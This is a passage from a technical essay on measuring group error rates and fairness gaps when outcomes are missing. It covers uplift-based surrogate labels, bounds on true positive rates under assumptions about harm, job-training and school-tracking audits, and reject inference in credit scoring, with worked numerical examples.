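The Starbucks results may still contain some real information, but without a comparison of this kind, the study cannot show how much of the 44% comes from the models and how much from having already seen the outcomes. Kadıoğlu and Michalský attribute the larger improvements at larger budgets to the uplift model ranking customers less well further down the list, but the same pattern appears here without any useful ranking.

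Even if the labels raised profit, the error rates measured with them could still be wrong. In the two-group example, 38 of the 100 people with S = 1 are responders, compared with 20 of the 100 people chosen by lottery. By the study's measure, the labels close 23% of the gap between the lottery and a perfect choice, but they overstate the TPR in group B by 90 percentage points.

### The fairness results

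Kadıoğlu and Michalský used the labels to compare error rates by age, sex and income in campaigns 1 and 8. A positive difference (in percentage points) or a ratio above 1 means a higher error rate for older, female or higher-income customers.

| | Campaign 1: age | Sex | Income | Campaign 8: age | Sex | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of selection rates | 1.23 | 1.86 | 2.71 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
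| Difference in selection rates | 2.1 | 6.6 | 9.8 | −0.6 | −2.7 | −4.0 |
| Difference in TPR | −2.6 | 0.8 | −2.2 | −2.0 | 1.3 | −3.5 |
| Difference in FPR | 2.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 | −0.7 | −3.6 | −4.5 |

Five of the six ratios fall outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2 that they treat as acceptable. All the differences in error rates are within their 20-point limit, and they conclude that this increases confidence in the uplift model.

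They could have tested that conclusion by calculating the same error rates with the oracle, which gives a better decision for every customer, and checking whether the surrogate labels gave similar gaps. They mention that the oracle could serve as the truth labels, but they report fairness results only for the surrogate. The experiment therefore offers some evidence about profit but none about whether the labels measure group differences correctly, which was their purpose.

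The 20-point limit is also too generous. It comes from the "80% rule" in American federal guidelines on employee selection, which compares selection rates as a ratio. Kadıoğlu and Michalský turn it into a limit on differences. A policy that gives an offer to 2% of the responders in one group and 18% in another passes, because the difference is only 16 points, although responders in the second group are nine times as likely to get an offer. When only 10% of customers receive an offer, most error rates are low, so a gap of 20 points is hard to reach.

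The income result in campaign 1 illustrates this. The ratio and difference in selection rates imply that the model selected about 15.5% of higher-income customers and 5.7% of lower-income customers. With so few lower-income customers selected, an FPR difference of 12.7 points means that the FPR for higher-income customers was roughly three times as high, or more, yet the result still passes.

A ratio of rates doesn't depend on group size, though it is less precise when one group is small and should then be reported with a margin of error. Kadıoğlu and Michalský give less weight to the ratios because one group in the data is much smaller than the other, but that is no reason to prefer a different measure.

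### Averaging over similar people

The main argument for the algorithm is that it reuses models the organisation has already built and requires only subtraction and sorting, so an auditor with little data doesn't have to set some aside to train new ones. Kadıoğlu and Michalský add that it allows for the treatment harming some people, and that one of the two terms in each surrogate uplift is a recorded outcome and so contains no error. They accept that the labels will be poor if the models are poor, and call for research on how sample size and the share of good outcomes affect the labels.

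The recorded outcome is correct, but that doesn't solve the problem, because the error comes from using a single noisy difference as one person's label. In the two-group example, both models are perfect, so the other term is correct as well, and the measured TPR in group B is still wrong by 90 points.

The *X-learner*, an established method for estimating uplift, starts with the same differences but averages them over similar people. It fits T and C, then calculates outcome − C for each treated person and T − outcome for each untreated person. It trains two more models to predict these differences from people's features, one on the treated people and one on the untreated people. Its final estimate is a weighted average of the two predictions. The two additional models do the averaging over similar people, though Kadıoğlu and Michalský see the need for four models instead of two as a disadvantage.

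In group B, 30% of the trained people have a surrogate uplift of 0.90 and 70% have −0.10, which averages 0.20. Among the untrained, 10% have −0.70 and 90% have 0.30, which also averages 0.20. The same calculation gives 0.20 in group A. The X-learner's averaging therefore removes the false gap between the groups, but it also leaves no basis for labelling members of the same group differently.

*Doubly robust* estimation adds protection against errors in the models. If R is the recorded outcome and e is the chance that the policy treats a person with these features, each person's score is

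- T − C + (R − T) / e, if the policy treated them
- T − C − (R − C) / (1 − e), if it did not.

The last term corrects the models' predictions using their errors on the recorded outcomes. The average score is right if either the models or the treatment chances are right, as long as everyone had some chance of each decision. Suppose both models wrongly predict 0.20 for everyone in group B, implying that training has no effect. The surrogate uplifts then average 0.10, half the true effect. The doubly robust scores average 1.0 for the 10% who were trained and 0.11 for the other 90%, so the overall average is 0.20, the correct value.

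Kadıoğlu and Michalský describe their algorithm as a special case of this method. The algebra supports this, because dividing by 1 instead of by e or 1 − e reduces the two scores to R − C and T − R. Dividing by 1 is correct for a policy that treats everyone above a cutoff and nobody below it. But under such a policy the cutoff fully determines each person's decision, so the scores lose the protection that makes doubly robust estimation worth using. If C is wrong about the people above the cutoff, the campaign has no untreated people like them whose outcomes could reveal the mistake.

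Doubly robust scores make even worse individual labels than surrogate uplifts. With perfect models, a trained person in group B who finds a job has a score of 0.20 + 0.70 / 0.10, or 7.2, although training cannot change anyone's outcome by more than 1. The scores are useful only when averaged over many people. An auditor can use these averages to calculate a group's error rates without labelling anyone in it.

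## Measuring group error rates without labelling individuals

To calculate a group's TPR, an auditor needs to know how many responders the group contains and how many of them the policy selected, but not who they are. Kallus and Zhou (2019) proved in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* that even a perfect randomised trial, which measures average effects well, does not determine the TPR. They also showed that the TPR can be calculated from a trial by assuming that the treatment harms nobody, and how much the calculated TPR can change if that assumption is slightly wrong.

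### Why a perfect trial is not enough

A trial shows how many people do well with a treatment and how many do well without it, but not how many would do well either way. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) gives an example with two kinds of patients.

| Of every 100 patients | Kind 1 | Kind 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive only if treated (responders) | 20 | 50 |
| Survive only if untreated (harmed) | 0 | 30 |
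| Survive either way | 40 | 10 |
| Die either way | 40 | 10 |
| **Survivors if all are treated** | **60** | **60** |
| **Survivors if none are treated** | **40** | **40** |

A trial would produce only the last two rows, which are the same for both kinds. The uplift is 0.20 in each, although the second kind has two and a half times as many responders. The reason is that each harmed patient cancels out one responder in the average:

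uplift = share of responders − share harmed.

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients of each kind and treats only one kind. If it treats kind 1, it treats 20 of the 70 responders, a TPR of 29%. If it treats kind 2, its TPR is 71%. However large the trial, an auditor with only its results can't tell these cases apart, or rule out that both kinds are like kind 1, which would make the TPR 50%.

Kallus and Zhou's proof uses an example of this type. The pairing can also differ between two groups, such as women and men, without changing the data, so the trial doesn't determine the gap between them either.

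### Error rates when nobody is harmed

If the treatment harms nobody, the share harmed is zero and uplift is the chance that a person is a responder. Statisticians call this assumption *monotone treatment response*. The TPR then follows in three steps, all within one group. E means an average and P means a share of the group.

1. The share of the group who are responders is E[uplift].
2. The share who are responders and whom the policy selects is E[uplift | selected] × P(selected).
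3. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of responders whom the policy selects:

TPR = E[uplift | selected] × P(selected) / E[uplift].

The same argument gives the *true negative rate* (TNR), the share of non-responders whom the policy leaves out:

TNR = E[1 − uplift | not selected] × P(not selected) / E[1 − uplift].

The FPR is 1 − TNR.

With trial data, an auditor can apply these formulas without estimating each person's uplift. The auditor only needs to mark which participants the policy would have selected, then compare treated and untreated participants among those selected and among the rest. Suppose an employment office ran a trial with 1,000 older jobseekers and trained a randomly chosen half.

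| Older jobseekers | Trained, found a job | Untrained, found a job | Average uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 whom the policy would select | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.30 |
| 800 whom it would not | 160 of 400 | 120 of 400 | 0.10 |
| All 1,000 | 220 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 0.14 |

The TPR is 0.30 × 0.20 / 0.14, or 43%, and the FPR is 0.70 × 0.20 / 0.86, or 16%. If the policy would select 500 of 1,000 younger jobseekers, and the average uplifts are again 0.30 for those selected and 0.10 for the rest, their TPR is 75% and their FPR is 44%.

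The office misses far more of the older responders, even though it may have applied the same cutoff to everyone and selected exactly the people who gain most on average. Kallus and Zhou stress that even the most efficient policy can produce such gaps, because the recorded features, which the organisation usually chooses, may predict response more accurately in one group than in another.

An auditor can't tell from a gap alone what caused it. Training may work less well for one group because its members face discrimination from employers, or because they want jobs for which job-search help makes little difference. Kallus and Zhou see discrimination as a problem but think the difference in job preferences may be harmless. For programmes that provide a benefit, they consider TPR gaps more serious than TNR gaps, since a low TPR means that people who would gain are going without. A TNR gap means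 that one group gets more places for people whom the programme won't help.

### When the assumption is plausible

*Classifying Treatment Responders Under Causal Effect Monotonicity* (Kallus, 2019) gives the example of an advertisement, which may not persuade someone to visit a shop but should not make them less likely to. The assumption can also apply to treatments that cause harm. An anticoagulant can only make a haemorrhage more likely, so an auditor would reverse the labels and count the people in whom the drug causes one.

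The case for job training is weaker and depends on the outcome. A four-month course takes time away from looking for work, so it is more likely to keep someone from finding a job within six months than within two years.

Data can disprove the assumption but not confirm it. Kallus (2022) showed in *What's the Harm?* that among people with the same features, the share harmed lies between C − T (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of C and 1 − T, where C and T are again the chances of a good outcome without and with treatment. If training lowers employment in some identifiable group of jobseekers, it must harm some of them. But if it raises employment in every such group, the data are consistent with no harm and usually also with a lot of harm. In the table of patients above, the share harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 40%.

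The formula can give an impossible TPR when the treatment harms some people. Suppose a policy selects half of a group, and the average uplift is 0.10 among those selected and −0.02 among the rest. The formula then gives a TPR of 0.05 / 0.04, or 125%. Sampling error can also produce such a result, but if it persists in a large trial, the treatment harms some people.

Even if the assumption fails, the formula gives the net number of additional jobs the policy produces, as a share of the number the office would get by training the whole group. In the example, the policy produces 6 additional jobs per 100 older jobseekers, compared with 14 if the office trained all of them, and 15 per 100 younger ones, compared with 20. Those four numbers don't depend on how each person's outcomes with and without training pair up, so the auditor should report them alongside the TPR. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025)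 argues against defining harm by comparing a person's two potential outcomes at all. It proposes comparing results across the population instead, which a trial can measure.

### Allowing for some harm

Kallus and Zhou relax the assumption by allowing the treatment to harm up to a share B of people with any given features. The TPR can then be estimated only as a range. Uplift is the share of people who respond minus the share who are harmed, so if anyone is harmed, there are more responders than the uplift suggests. The TPR is lowest if all the harm is among people the policy left out, because the policy then missed more responders, and highest if all the harm is among those it selected.

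Let s be the share selected, u1 the average uplift among them and u0 the average uplift among the rest. Let b1 and b0 be the most harm possible in each set, which is B or the limit set by the data, whichever is smaller. Then

lowest TPR = u1 × s / [u1 × s + (u0 + b0) × (1 − s)]

highest TPR = (u1 + b1) × s / [(u1 + b1) × s + u0 × (1 − s)].

Take a group in which everyone has an uplift of 0.20 and the office selects 10% at random. If nobody is harmed, the TPR is 0.10. With B = 0.05,

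- the lowest TPR is 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.225) = 0.082
- the highest TPR is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.180) = 0.122.

The gap between two such groups is therefore between about −0.04 and 0.04. The auditor finds the lower end by subtracting the second group's highest possible TPR from the first group's lowest, and the upper end by subtracting the second group's lowest from the first group's highest.

These bounds are wider than necessary for a lottery. Random selection selects responders and harmed people at the same rate, so the TPR is exactly 10% however many people are harmed. The formulas do not assume random selection because they are meant for policies that select on recorded features, where the people selected may differ from the rest in how often the treatment harms them.

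Choosing B is the difficult part. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming a limit on the correlation between a person's two outcomes instead, because practitioners often have a rough idea of it. For example, patients in good general health tend to do better with or without a drug. If the correlation is not negative, the share harmed is at most C × (1 − T).

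The table below applies these limits to the two groups from the earlier lottery example. In group A, C is 0.40 and T is 0.60. In group B, C is 0.10 and T is 0.30.

| Limit on harm | TPR in group A | TPR in group B | Gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody harmed | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| At most 5% harmed | 8.2% to 12.2% | 8.2% to 12.2% | −4 to 4 points |
| Correlation not negative (at most 16% harmed in A, 7% in B) | 5.8% to 16.7% | 7.6% to 13.0% | −7 to 9 points |
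| No limit beyond the data (at most 40% in A, 10% in B) | 3.6% to 25.0% | 6.9% to 14.3% | −11 to 18 points |

Group B's ranges are narrower in the last two rows because only 10% of its members would find a job without training, so training can keep at most 10% of them from finding one. The calculation by Wu and colleagues also shows how strong the no-harm assumption is. If group A's employment outcomes with and without training were unrelated, training would harm 16% of its members. It would harm nobody only if the correlation between those outcomes were 0.67, the highest that group A's employment rates allow.

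Some gaps remain even after allowing for a good deal of harm. In the example of older and younger jobseekers, the TPR gap was 32 points. With B = 0.05, it lies between 20 and 44 points, and it stays above zero until B reaches about 0.16. An auditor can report that value of B and let readers judge whether that much harm is plausible.

Kallus and Zhou's formulas need one correction because they let the share harmed be as low as zero for everyone, even for people with negative uplift, some of whom the treatment must harm. For those people, the auditor should set the smallest possible share of responders to zero rather than a negative number.

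### The French job-training audit

Kallus and Zhou tried their method on a large French experiment that randomly assigned jobseekers to a control group, a publicly run programme or a privately run one. They compared the public programme with the control group, using data on about 7,950 people, 3,385 of them in the programme. The programme raised employment by 2.3 percentage points on average. They audited a hypothetical policy that would offer the programme to everyone whose estimated uplift was above a cutoff. They estimated uplift on half the data, measured error rates on the other half, and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

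| Groups compared | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| French and other nationals | Little or no gap | May differ significantly |
| Women and others | Little or no gap | May differ significantly, with women who would not respond less likely to get a place |
| Under 26 and older | Gap of up to about 10 points, with older responders less likely to get a place | May differ significantly |

The age gap in TPR appeared to remain across the range the bounds allowed. The ranking of jobseekers showed a disparity in the same direction, since younger people who would not respond were ranked above older people who would respond, more often than the reverse.

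The bounds on the TPR were wide, however, because the effect was so small. If no one is harmed, only about 2 people in 100 are responders, so a little hidden harm can make the true number several times larger. Suppose everyone in a group has an uplift of 0.023 and the policy selects 10% of them. With B = 0.05, the TPR could be anywhere from 3% to 26%, and even with B = 0.01 it could be from 7% to 14%. If the uplift were 0.20, the range with B = 0.05 would be 8% to 12%.

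The bounds don't include sampling error, which adds further uncertainty. With half of 7,950 people, the average effect has a margin of error of up to about 3 points, which is larger than the effect itself. The margin is wider still within each age group. Averaging over many splits makes the result more stable but adds no data. Kallus and Zhou also ignored regional differences in the chance of getting a place.

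The no-harm assumption was false for this programme. Kallus reanalysed the same experiment in 2022 and found that moving everyone from standard benefits to the public programme would leave some people without a job they would otherwise have found within six months. When he used jobseekers' features, the lower bound on the share harmed was above zero even after allowing for sampling error, whereas without them it was zero. The age gap is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't reliably measure how many older responders such a policy would miss.

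### When nobody has randomised the decision itself

The no-harm assumption gives a single TPR only if the auditor knows the average uplift. Ichino, Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?*, studied a case where the average uplift could not be known. Dutch primary-school teachers recommend a secondary-school track for each pupil. Pupils then take a national test, and teachers must reconsider their advice for anyone who scores at or above a cutoff, though they don't have to change it.

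Pupils who score exactly at the cutoff are very similar to those one point below it, so which of them get a second look is close to random. The upgrade itself is not random, because teachers chose which pupils to upgrade. They upgraded only about 4% to 20% of pupils at the cutoff, depending on the track and year. The responders here are "helpable" pupils, who complete a higher track only if their teacher recommends it. Even assuming that an upgrade never stops anyone from completing a higher track, Ichino and colleagues could only narrow the share of helpable pupils to between 4% and 68%.

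Ichino and colleagues could still tell whether the second look improved the advice. Pupils at the cutoff were 4.4 percentage points more likely to complete a higher track, and those additional successes must be helpable pupils whom teachers upgraded because of the test. At most 68% of pupils were helpable, so the second look raised the TPR by at least 6 points (4.4% divided by 68%). An auditor comparing two policies may need only a one-sided bound like this. Ichino and colleagues also report that the upgrades made advice fairer to immigrant pupils and those from poorer families.

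The study also shows why a single false positive rate can hide important differences among non-responders. Some complete the higher track whatever their teacher recommends, so an upgrade saves them from changing tracks later. Others never complete it, so an upgrade puts them in the wrong class. The second look raised the upgrade rate in this latter group by at least 7 percentage points.

*Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) therefore proposes a stricter standard, under which a policy must select people of each type at the same rate in every group. If a trial has randomised the decision and the decision harms nobody, an auditor can calculate these rates by replacing uplift in the TPR formula with C for people who would succeed either way and with 1 − T for people who would fail either way.

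### What the auditor gains and gives up

Group formulas avoid the noise that makes individual labels unreliable. In the lottery example, the no-harm formula gives the correct TPR in both groups, without the false gap that the surrogate ground truth algorithm produced. The auditor can also vary B to show how much the result depends on the assumption, which is harder to do with finished labels.

The auditor cannot list the people whom the policy wronged. An individual label in Kallus's 2019 paper shows why. In a trial that treats half the participants at random, S = 1 for treated people with a good outcome and for untreated people with a bad one. If the treatment harms nobody, every responder (someone the treatment helps) gets S = 1, but each non-responder also has a one-half chance of getting it. Among 1,000 people with 200 responders, about 600 get S = 1, and about 400 of those, or two thirds,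 are non-responders. The auditor can still recover the number of responders, since 2 × 600 − 1,000 = 200.

Staff therefore can't read the files of the responders they missed, or of the people a treatment harmed, to find out what went wrong, and an organisation can't compensate them individually. Kallus suggests starting by comparing the kinds of people whose estimated uplift is zero or negative with everyone else, which may at least show where to look.

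Any remedy has to apply to a whole group or to everyone with certain features. The office in the example could offer more places to older jobseekers, or collect better information about who among them would benefit. But if an older man it turned down is still out of work and asks whether the course would have got him a job, the office can only tell him that the course would have got jobs for about one in seven people like him.

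## Filling in outcomes for applicants who were rejected

A lender's records lack outcomes only for the applicants it rejected, and the credit industry calls filling them in *reject inference*. Lenders mostly use it to build new *scorecards*, the models that estimate an applicant's risk of default. *Reject Inference* (2025) describes a split between researchers who attribute any benefit to chance and those who see moderate gains. Individual labels can be less accurate for an audit than for a new scorecard, because the audit's error rates depend on how many rejected applicants would have repaid, not on which ones.

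### Five constructions

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and approves 700, and 70 of those borrowers default. A scorecard sorts applicants into four risk bands, but loan officers make the final decisions.

| Risk band | Approved | Defaulted | Default rate | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 28 | 5% | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 100 |
| 3 | 40 | 16 | 40% | 100 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 100 |
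| All | 700 | 70 | 10% | 300 |

The crudest method is to label every rejected applicant as bad. This assumes that the lender never turns down anyone who would have repaid, and the audit is supposed to find out whether that is true.

A *hard cutoff* labels rejected applicants as defaulters if their predicted risk is above a threshold and as repayers if it is below. It assumes that the scorecard's predictions hold for rejected applicants and that everyone on the same side of the threshold would have had the same outcome.

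*Parcelling* assigns labels at random within each band, in proportion to an assumed default rate. If rejected applicants default as often as approved ones in the same band, 20, 40 and 60 of them default in bands 2 to 4, or 40% of the 300 overall. An auditor who thinks the loan officers spotted some of the worse risks can multiply the rates. A multiplier of 1.25 raises them to 25%, 50% and 75%, or 50% overall. Parcelling without a multiplier assumes that outcomes are missing at random within each band. Using a multiplier instead relies on the auditor having chosen the right one, which the lender's records can't confirm.

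*Reweighting* uses the approved applicants in each band to represent everyone in it, without labeling the rejected applicants. The 40 approved people in band 3 represent 140 applicants, so each counts 3.5 times, and each of the 10 in band 4 counts 11 times. Reweighting also assumes that outcomes are missing at random, and it needs enough approved applicants of every kind.

| Construction | Rejected applicants who would repay | Good applicants who were rejected | TPR | FPR |
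|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rejects bad | 0 | 0% | 100% | 19% |
| Cutoff at 30% risk | 100 | 14% | 86% | 26% |
| Cutoff at 50% risk | 200 | 24% | 76% | 41% |
| Parcelling, 40% default | 180 | 22% | 78% | 37% |
| Parcelling, 50% default | 150 | 19% | 81% | 32% |
| Reweighting | 180 | 22% | 78% | 37% |

Reweighting gives the same estimates as the first version of parcelling because both use the default rates of approved applicants. But those rates can be based on very few people. If one more of the 10 approved applicants in band 4 had defaulted, the estimate for the rejected applicants in that band would rise from 60 defaults to 70.

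Real weights can be far more extreme. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalysed 9,780 applications to a German bank that had approved 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones. One approved applicant had a weight of 307, and the 4,000 approved applications carried about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones. At Lending Club, an American online lender, 66% of the applications declined in 2014 had credit scores below the lowest score the company funded, so no weighting of its borrowers can represent those applicants.

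Funded and rejected applicants with matching records may still differ. *Hidden Tails* (2026) points out that Lending Club's public files record some of the same features differently for the two groups. For example, the credit department may already have reduced the amount shown for a funded loan, while a rejected application shows the full amount requested.

### Modelling approval and repayment together

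The fifth construction allows for the possibility that loan officers knew something the file leaves out. The economist James Heckman published the original version in 1979. One equation predicts approval and another predicts repayment, and the model lets the unrecorded influences on approval and repayment be correlated. If people approved despite a weak file repay more often than their file suggests, the officers probably saw something good in them. The model then predicts that rejected applicants with the same file would repay less often than the approved ones.

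This correction assumes that the unrecorded influences follow a particular distribution, usually the normal distribution. In practice it also needs a recorded factor that affected approval but not repayment, because without one the result depends entirely on the assumed distribution.

Another type of joint model needs the reverse, a characteristic that predicts repayment but had no influence of its own on approval. A 2013 analysis of the German bank, co-written by Bücker, used the number of months at the current address. In his new paper, Bücker found that this hardly predicted repayment, and that none of the bank's other 12 characteristics would have met the requirement either. The 2013 estimate implied that the odds of approval were 939 times higher for a good applicant than for a bad one with the same file. His reanalysis gives a rough range of 1.6 to about 630,000 for that ratio.

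Bücker shows that this problem is built into scorecard lending. A scorecard uses whatever characteristics help predict default, so any characteristic that predicts repayment will normally have influenced approval too.

### Drawing labels from probabilities

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) proposes Bayesian evaluation, a method for evaluating scorecards. It resembles parcelling, but gives each person their own probability and repeats the random labelling many times.

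1. Collect approved and rejected applications from the same period, in the proportions in which the lender approved and rejected them.
2. Give each rejected applicant a *prior*, an assumed probability of default. This can be the score the lender used at the time, adjusted so that predicted risks match actual default rates.
3. Draw a label for each rejected applicant at random. Someone with a prior of 0.40 gets the label "default" in 40% of draws.
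4. Calculate the measure, such as the TPR, using the real outcomes of approved applicants and the drawn labels of rejected ones.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the average of the results settles, and report that average.

For the Monedo data described below, Kozodoi and colleagues made at least 100 draws and set the limit for further change in the average at one millionth. As printed, the loop in their pseudocode also stops whenever the average falls, so an auditor who copies it should compare the absolute size of the change with this limit.

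In the example, with priors of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60 in bands 2 to 4, the average TPR is 78%, and about 95% of draws give a TPR between 76% and 79%. That range reflects only random variation between draws. If the true default rate among rejected applicants is 50%, the TPR is 81%, which is outside that range. Despite its name, the method never uses data to update the prior, so the auditor should repeat the calculation with several priors and report how much the result changes.

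Drawing labels at random works better than using a cutoff, because a cutoff rounds every probability to 0 or 1. A cutoff at 50% labels all 100 rejected applicants in band 3 as repayers, although 40 of them would default. It also mislabels 20 people in band 2 who would default and 40 in band 4 who would repay. In total it counts 100 defaults instead of 120, whereas random draws give 120 on average.

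If the priors are right, drawn labels are correct for 57% of the rejected applicants, compared with 67% for cutoff labels. But the errors in the drawn labels cancel out in the totals, which determine the TPR and FPR.

For a single TPR, the auditor could skip the draws and add up the probabilities of repayment (80 + 60 + 40 = 180). Draws are useful for measures that depend on how a scorecard ranks people. A cutoff would distort these measures too, because it labels every low-risk applicant as repaying, which makes any scorecard that ranks people similarly look more accurate than it is.

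### The Monedo experiment

To test such a method, researchers need to know whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random without scoring them, including many it would normally have rejected. Kozodoi and colleagues used these loans to check estimates based on 39,579 approved and 18,047 rejected applications. They counted a borrower as bad after three consecutive months of missed payments.

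They estimated how well a scorecard would perform on all applicants, then compared the estimates with its performance on the random loans. One measure was the AUC, the chance that a scorecard ranks a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Another was the bad rate among accepts, the share of bad borrowers among the 20% to 40% of applicants the scorecard rates safest. The table gives the typical error of each estimate.

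| Evaluation method | Error in AUC | Error in bad rate among accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants only | 0.123 | 0.036 |
| Reweighting | 0.128 | 0.032 |
| Adapted doubly robust estimator | Not applicable | 0.117 |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 0.013 |

Bayesian evaluation removed about nine tenths of the error in the AUC and almost two thirds of the error in the bad rate. These errors matter because a lender that evaluates scorecards only on approved applicants can easily choose the wrong one. An earlier paper, *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019), compared many versions of a scorecard and found a rank correlation of only 0.013 between their AUCs on approved applicants and their AUCs on an unbiased sample.

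However, the random loans cannot have come from the same mix of applicants as the rest of the data. Of the approved borrowers, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of those approved at random. Even if all 18,047 rejected applicants had turned out bad, the rate for approved and rejected applicants together would have been only 58%, still below 66%. A likely reason is that the data contain too few rejected applications. Approved ones make up 69% of the scored applications, although Monedo historically approved only 20% to 40%. In simulations, Kozodoi and colleagues found that their method was accurate only when the mix was right. An auditor should therefore ask for every application from a given period, since a lender may have kept only some of the rejected applications.

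The experiment also did not test the TPR or FPR of any group. It supports the method for measuring overall performance, but an auditor who compares groups needs further evidence.

Imputed labels helped much less when Kozodoi and colleagues used them to train scorecards. A scorecard trained only on approved applicants had an AUC of 0.798 on the random loans. Labelling all rejects as bad reduced this to 0.668, and the standard joint model of approval and repayment reduced it to 0.744. A hard cutoff, parcelling and reweighting raised it to between 0.803 and 0.804. Their own method, which labels only a selected subset of rejects, reached 0.817 and lowered the bad rate among accepts from 23.9% to 22.1%. Using assumed loan sizes and interest rates, they calculated that better training would earn a lender up to 2.1 cents more per dollar lent, and that using better evaluation to decide how many people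 to approve would earn up to 5.7 cents more.

The disappointing record of reject inference in training is not a reason to avoid it in an audit. A scorecard has to predict which individuals will repay, and labels predicted from approved applicants add little information beyond those applicants' own data. In an audit, the labels only have to be right on average.

### Why the doubly robust estimator did badly

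Doubly robust estimation corrects a model's predictions using the model's errors on recorded outcomes. In the Monedo experiment, it did worse than ignoring the rejected applicants. But *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) bases its evaluation method on doubly robust estimation and reports good results.

One reason is that Kozodoi and colleagues changed the estimator. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that 66 of the 110 applicants in band 4 (60%) would repay. Among the 10 whom the lender approved, it predicts that 6 will repay, but only 4 do. Each of the 10 represents 11 applicants, so the standard estimator subtracts 2 × 11 = 22 from 66 and gets 44, the correct number. The version that Kozodoi and colleagues describe averages weighted recorded errors for approved applicants and weighted predicted errors for rejected ones, without this subtraction. For the bad rate,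 it also rounds the predicted errors to 0 or 1 at a cutoff.

The settings also differ. Ulichney and Coston estimate how well a model trained at one hospital would work at another, when doctors have ordered the relevant test for only some patients. Their method makes four assumptions:

- Outcomes at the first hospital are missing at random.
- Patients with the same features have the same risk in both hospitals.
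- Every kind of patient at the first hospital had some chance of being tested.
- The first hospital has enough patients like those at the second.

The third is plausible for doctors, who differ in which tests they order. It is much less plausible for a lender such as Monedo, whose fully automated system approved applicants using up to 2,409 features. Some kinds of applicants may never have received a loan, and for them the estimator is no longer protected against errors in the model.

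Doubly robust estimation works for averages of individual errors, which Ulichney and Coston calculate, but it doesn't directly give an AUC, which compares pairs of people.

Ulichney and Coston's main test used real patient records from American intensive care units, but they simulated the outcomes and hid some at random, with probabilities that depended on patients' features. The estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the first. In a further simulation, an unrecorded factor influenced both the outcome and whether it was recorded, and every method became more biased as that influence grew. They could not check the estimates on real outcomes, because nobody knew the results of tests that doctors had not ordered.

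An auditor can therefore use the standard estimator where the lender approved some applicants of every kind.

### When the prior comes from the scorecard under audit

The lender's own score is the easiest prior to obtain, but using it assumes that the scorecard is accurate for the applicants it helped to reject. Suppose only 30 of the 100 rejected applicants in band 4 would have defaulted, instead of the 60 the scores predict. The true TPR would then be 75%, but an audit using those scores as priors would still report 78%.

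A more pessimistic scorecard makes the lender look better. If the scorecard gave every rejected applicant a 90% chance of default, the measured TPR would be 95%, whatever those applicants would really have done. The scores will also always seem well calibrated among rejected applicants, because the auditor generated the labels from those scores.

*AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a scorecard for small businesses in Malaysia that was trained on approved applicants and then applied to 264 rejected ones. It rated 256 of them high risk, 8 medium risk and none low risk. Nobody observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid, so these ratings show only that the scorecard's results are consistent with the earlier decisions. The paper treats them as evidence that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk, but the scorecard and the earlier decisions could both be wrong about the same people.

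Kozodoi and colleagues recommend using the lender's scores anyway, because in their simulations even a poor prior gave better estimates than ignoring rejected applicants. In one simulation, they took the prior from the scorecard they were evaluating, after recalibrating it. The true bad rate among accepts was about 21%, but the estimate from approved applicants alone was 1.4%. Bayesian evaluation cut the typical error from 20 percentage points to 9, which is still large relative to a true rate of 21%. Ignoring rejected applicants is also a very weak baseline for an audit of past decisions, because it always gives a TPR of 100%.

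A better prior would use information that the scorecard did not, such as how rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders. A new model trained on the same approved loans is less independent of the scorecard than it looks, because its training data also lacks outcomes for rejected applicants. An auditor who has only the lender's scores should at least report how far the default rate among rejected applicants would have to differ from the rate the scores predict to change the audit's conclusion.

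### What imputed labels do to gaps between groups

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, show how errors in imputed labels carry over into a measured TPR gap. Within one group, let r be the share of applicants the lender rejected and g the share who count as good after imputation. Let e be the amount by which the imputed labels overstate the repayment rate among rejected applicants. Then

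measured TPR = true TPR × (1 − r × e / g).

The same labelling error therefore has different effects in groups with different rejection rates. Suppose group A is the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example. In group B, the lender approves 400 of 1,000 applicants, and 360 of those 400 repay. In both groups, 40% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted.

| Assumed default rate among rejected applicants | TPR in group A | TPR in group B | Gap |
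|---|---|---|---|
| 40% in both groups (correct) | 78% | 50% | 28 points |
| 60% in both groups | 84% | 60% | 24 points |
| 40% in A, 60% in B | 78% | 60% | 18 points |
| 100% in both groups | 100% | 100% | 0 |

In the second row, the labels are equally wrong about both groups, but the error raises the measured TPR more in group B, where the lender rejected twice as many people. The third row is more worrying because the fault that caused the gap also hides part of it. If a scorecard underestimates how likely group B is to repay, the lender rejects too many of its members, and an auditor who then uses the scores as priors concludes that few of those rejected would have repaid. Assuming that no rejected applicant would have repaid, or using only approved applicants, hides the gap completely.

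Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a lender could reduce the measured gap without treating anyone more fairly, because its decisions affect which labels it has to impute. They propose limiting the possible labelling error by reweighting applicants approved under earlier policies to resemble those the current policy rejects. This again requires the lender to have approved some people like those it now rejects, so their method encourages the lender to approve a wider range of applicants.

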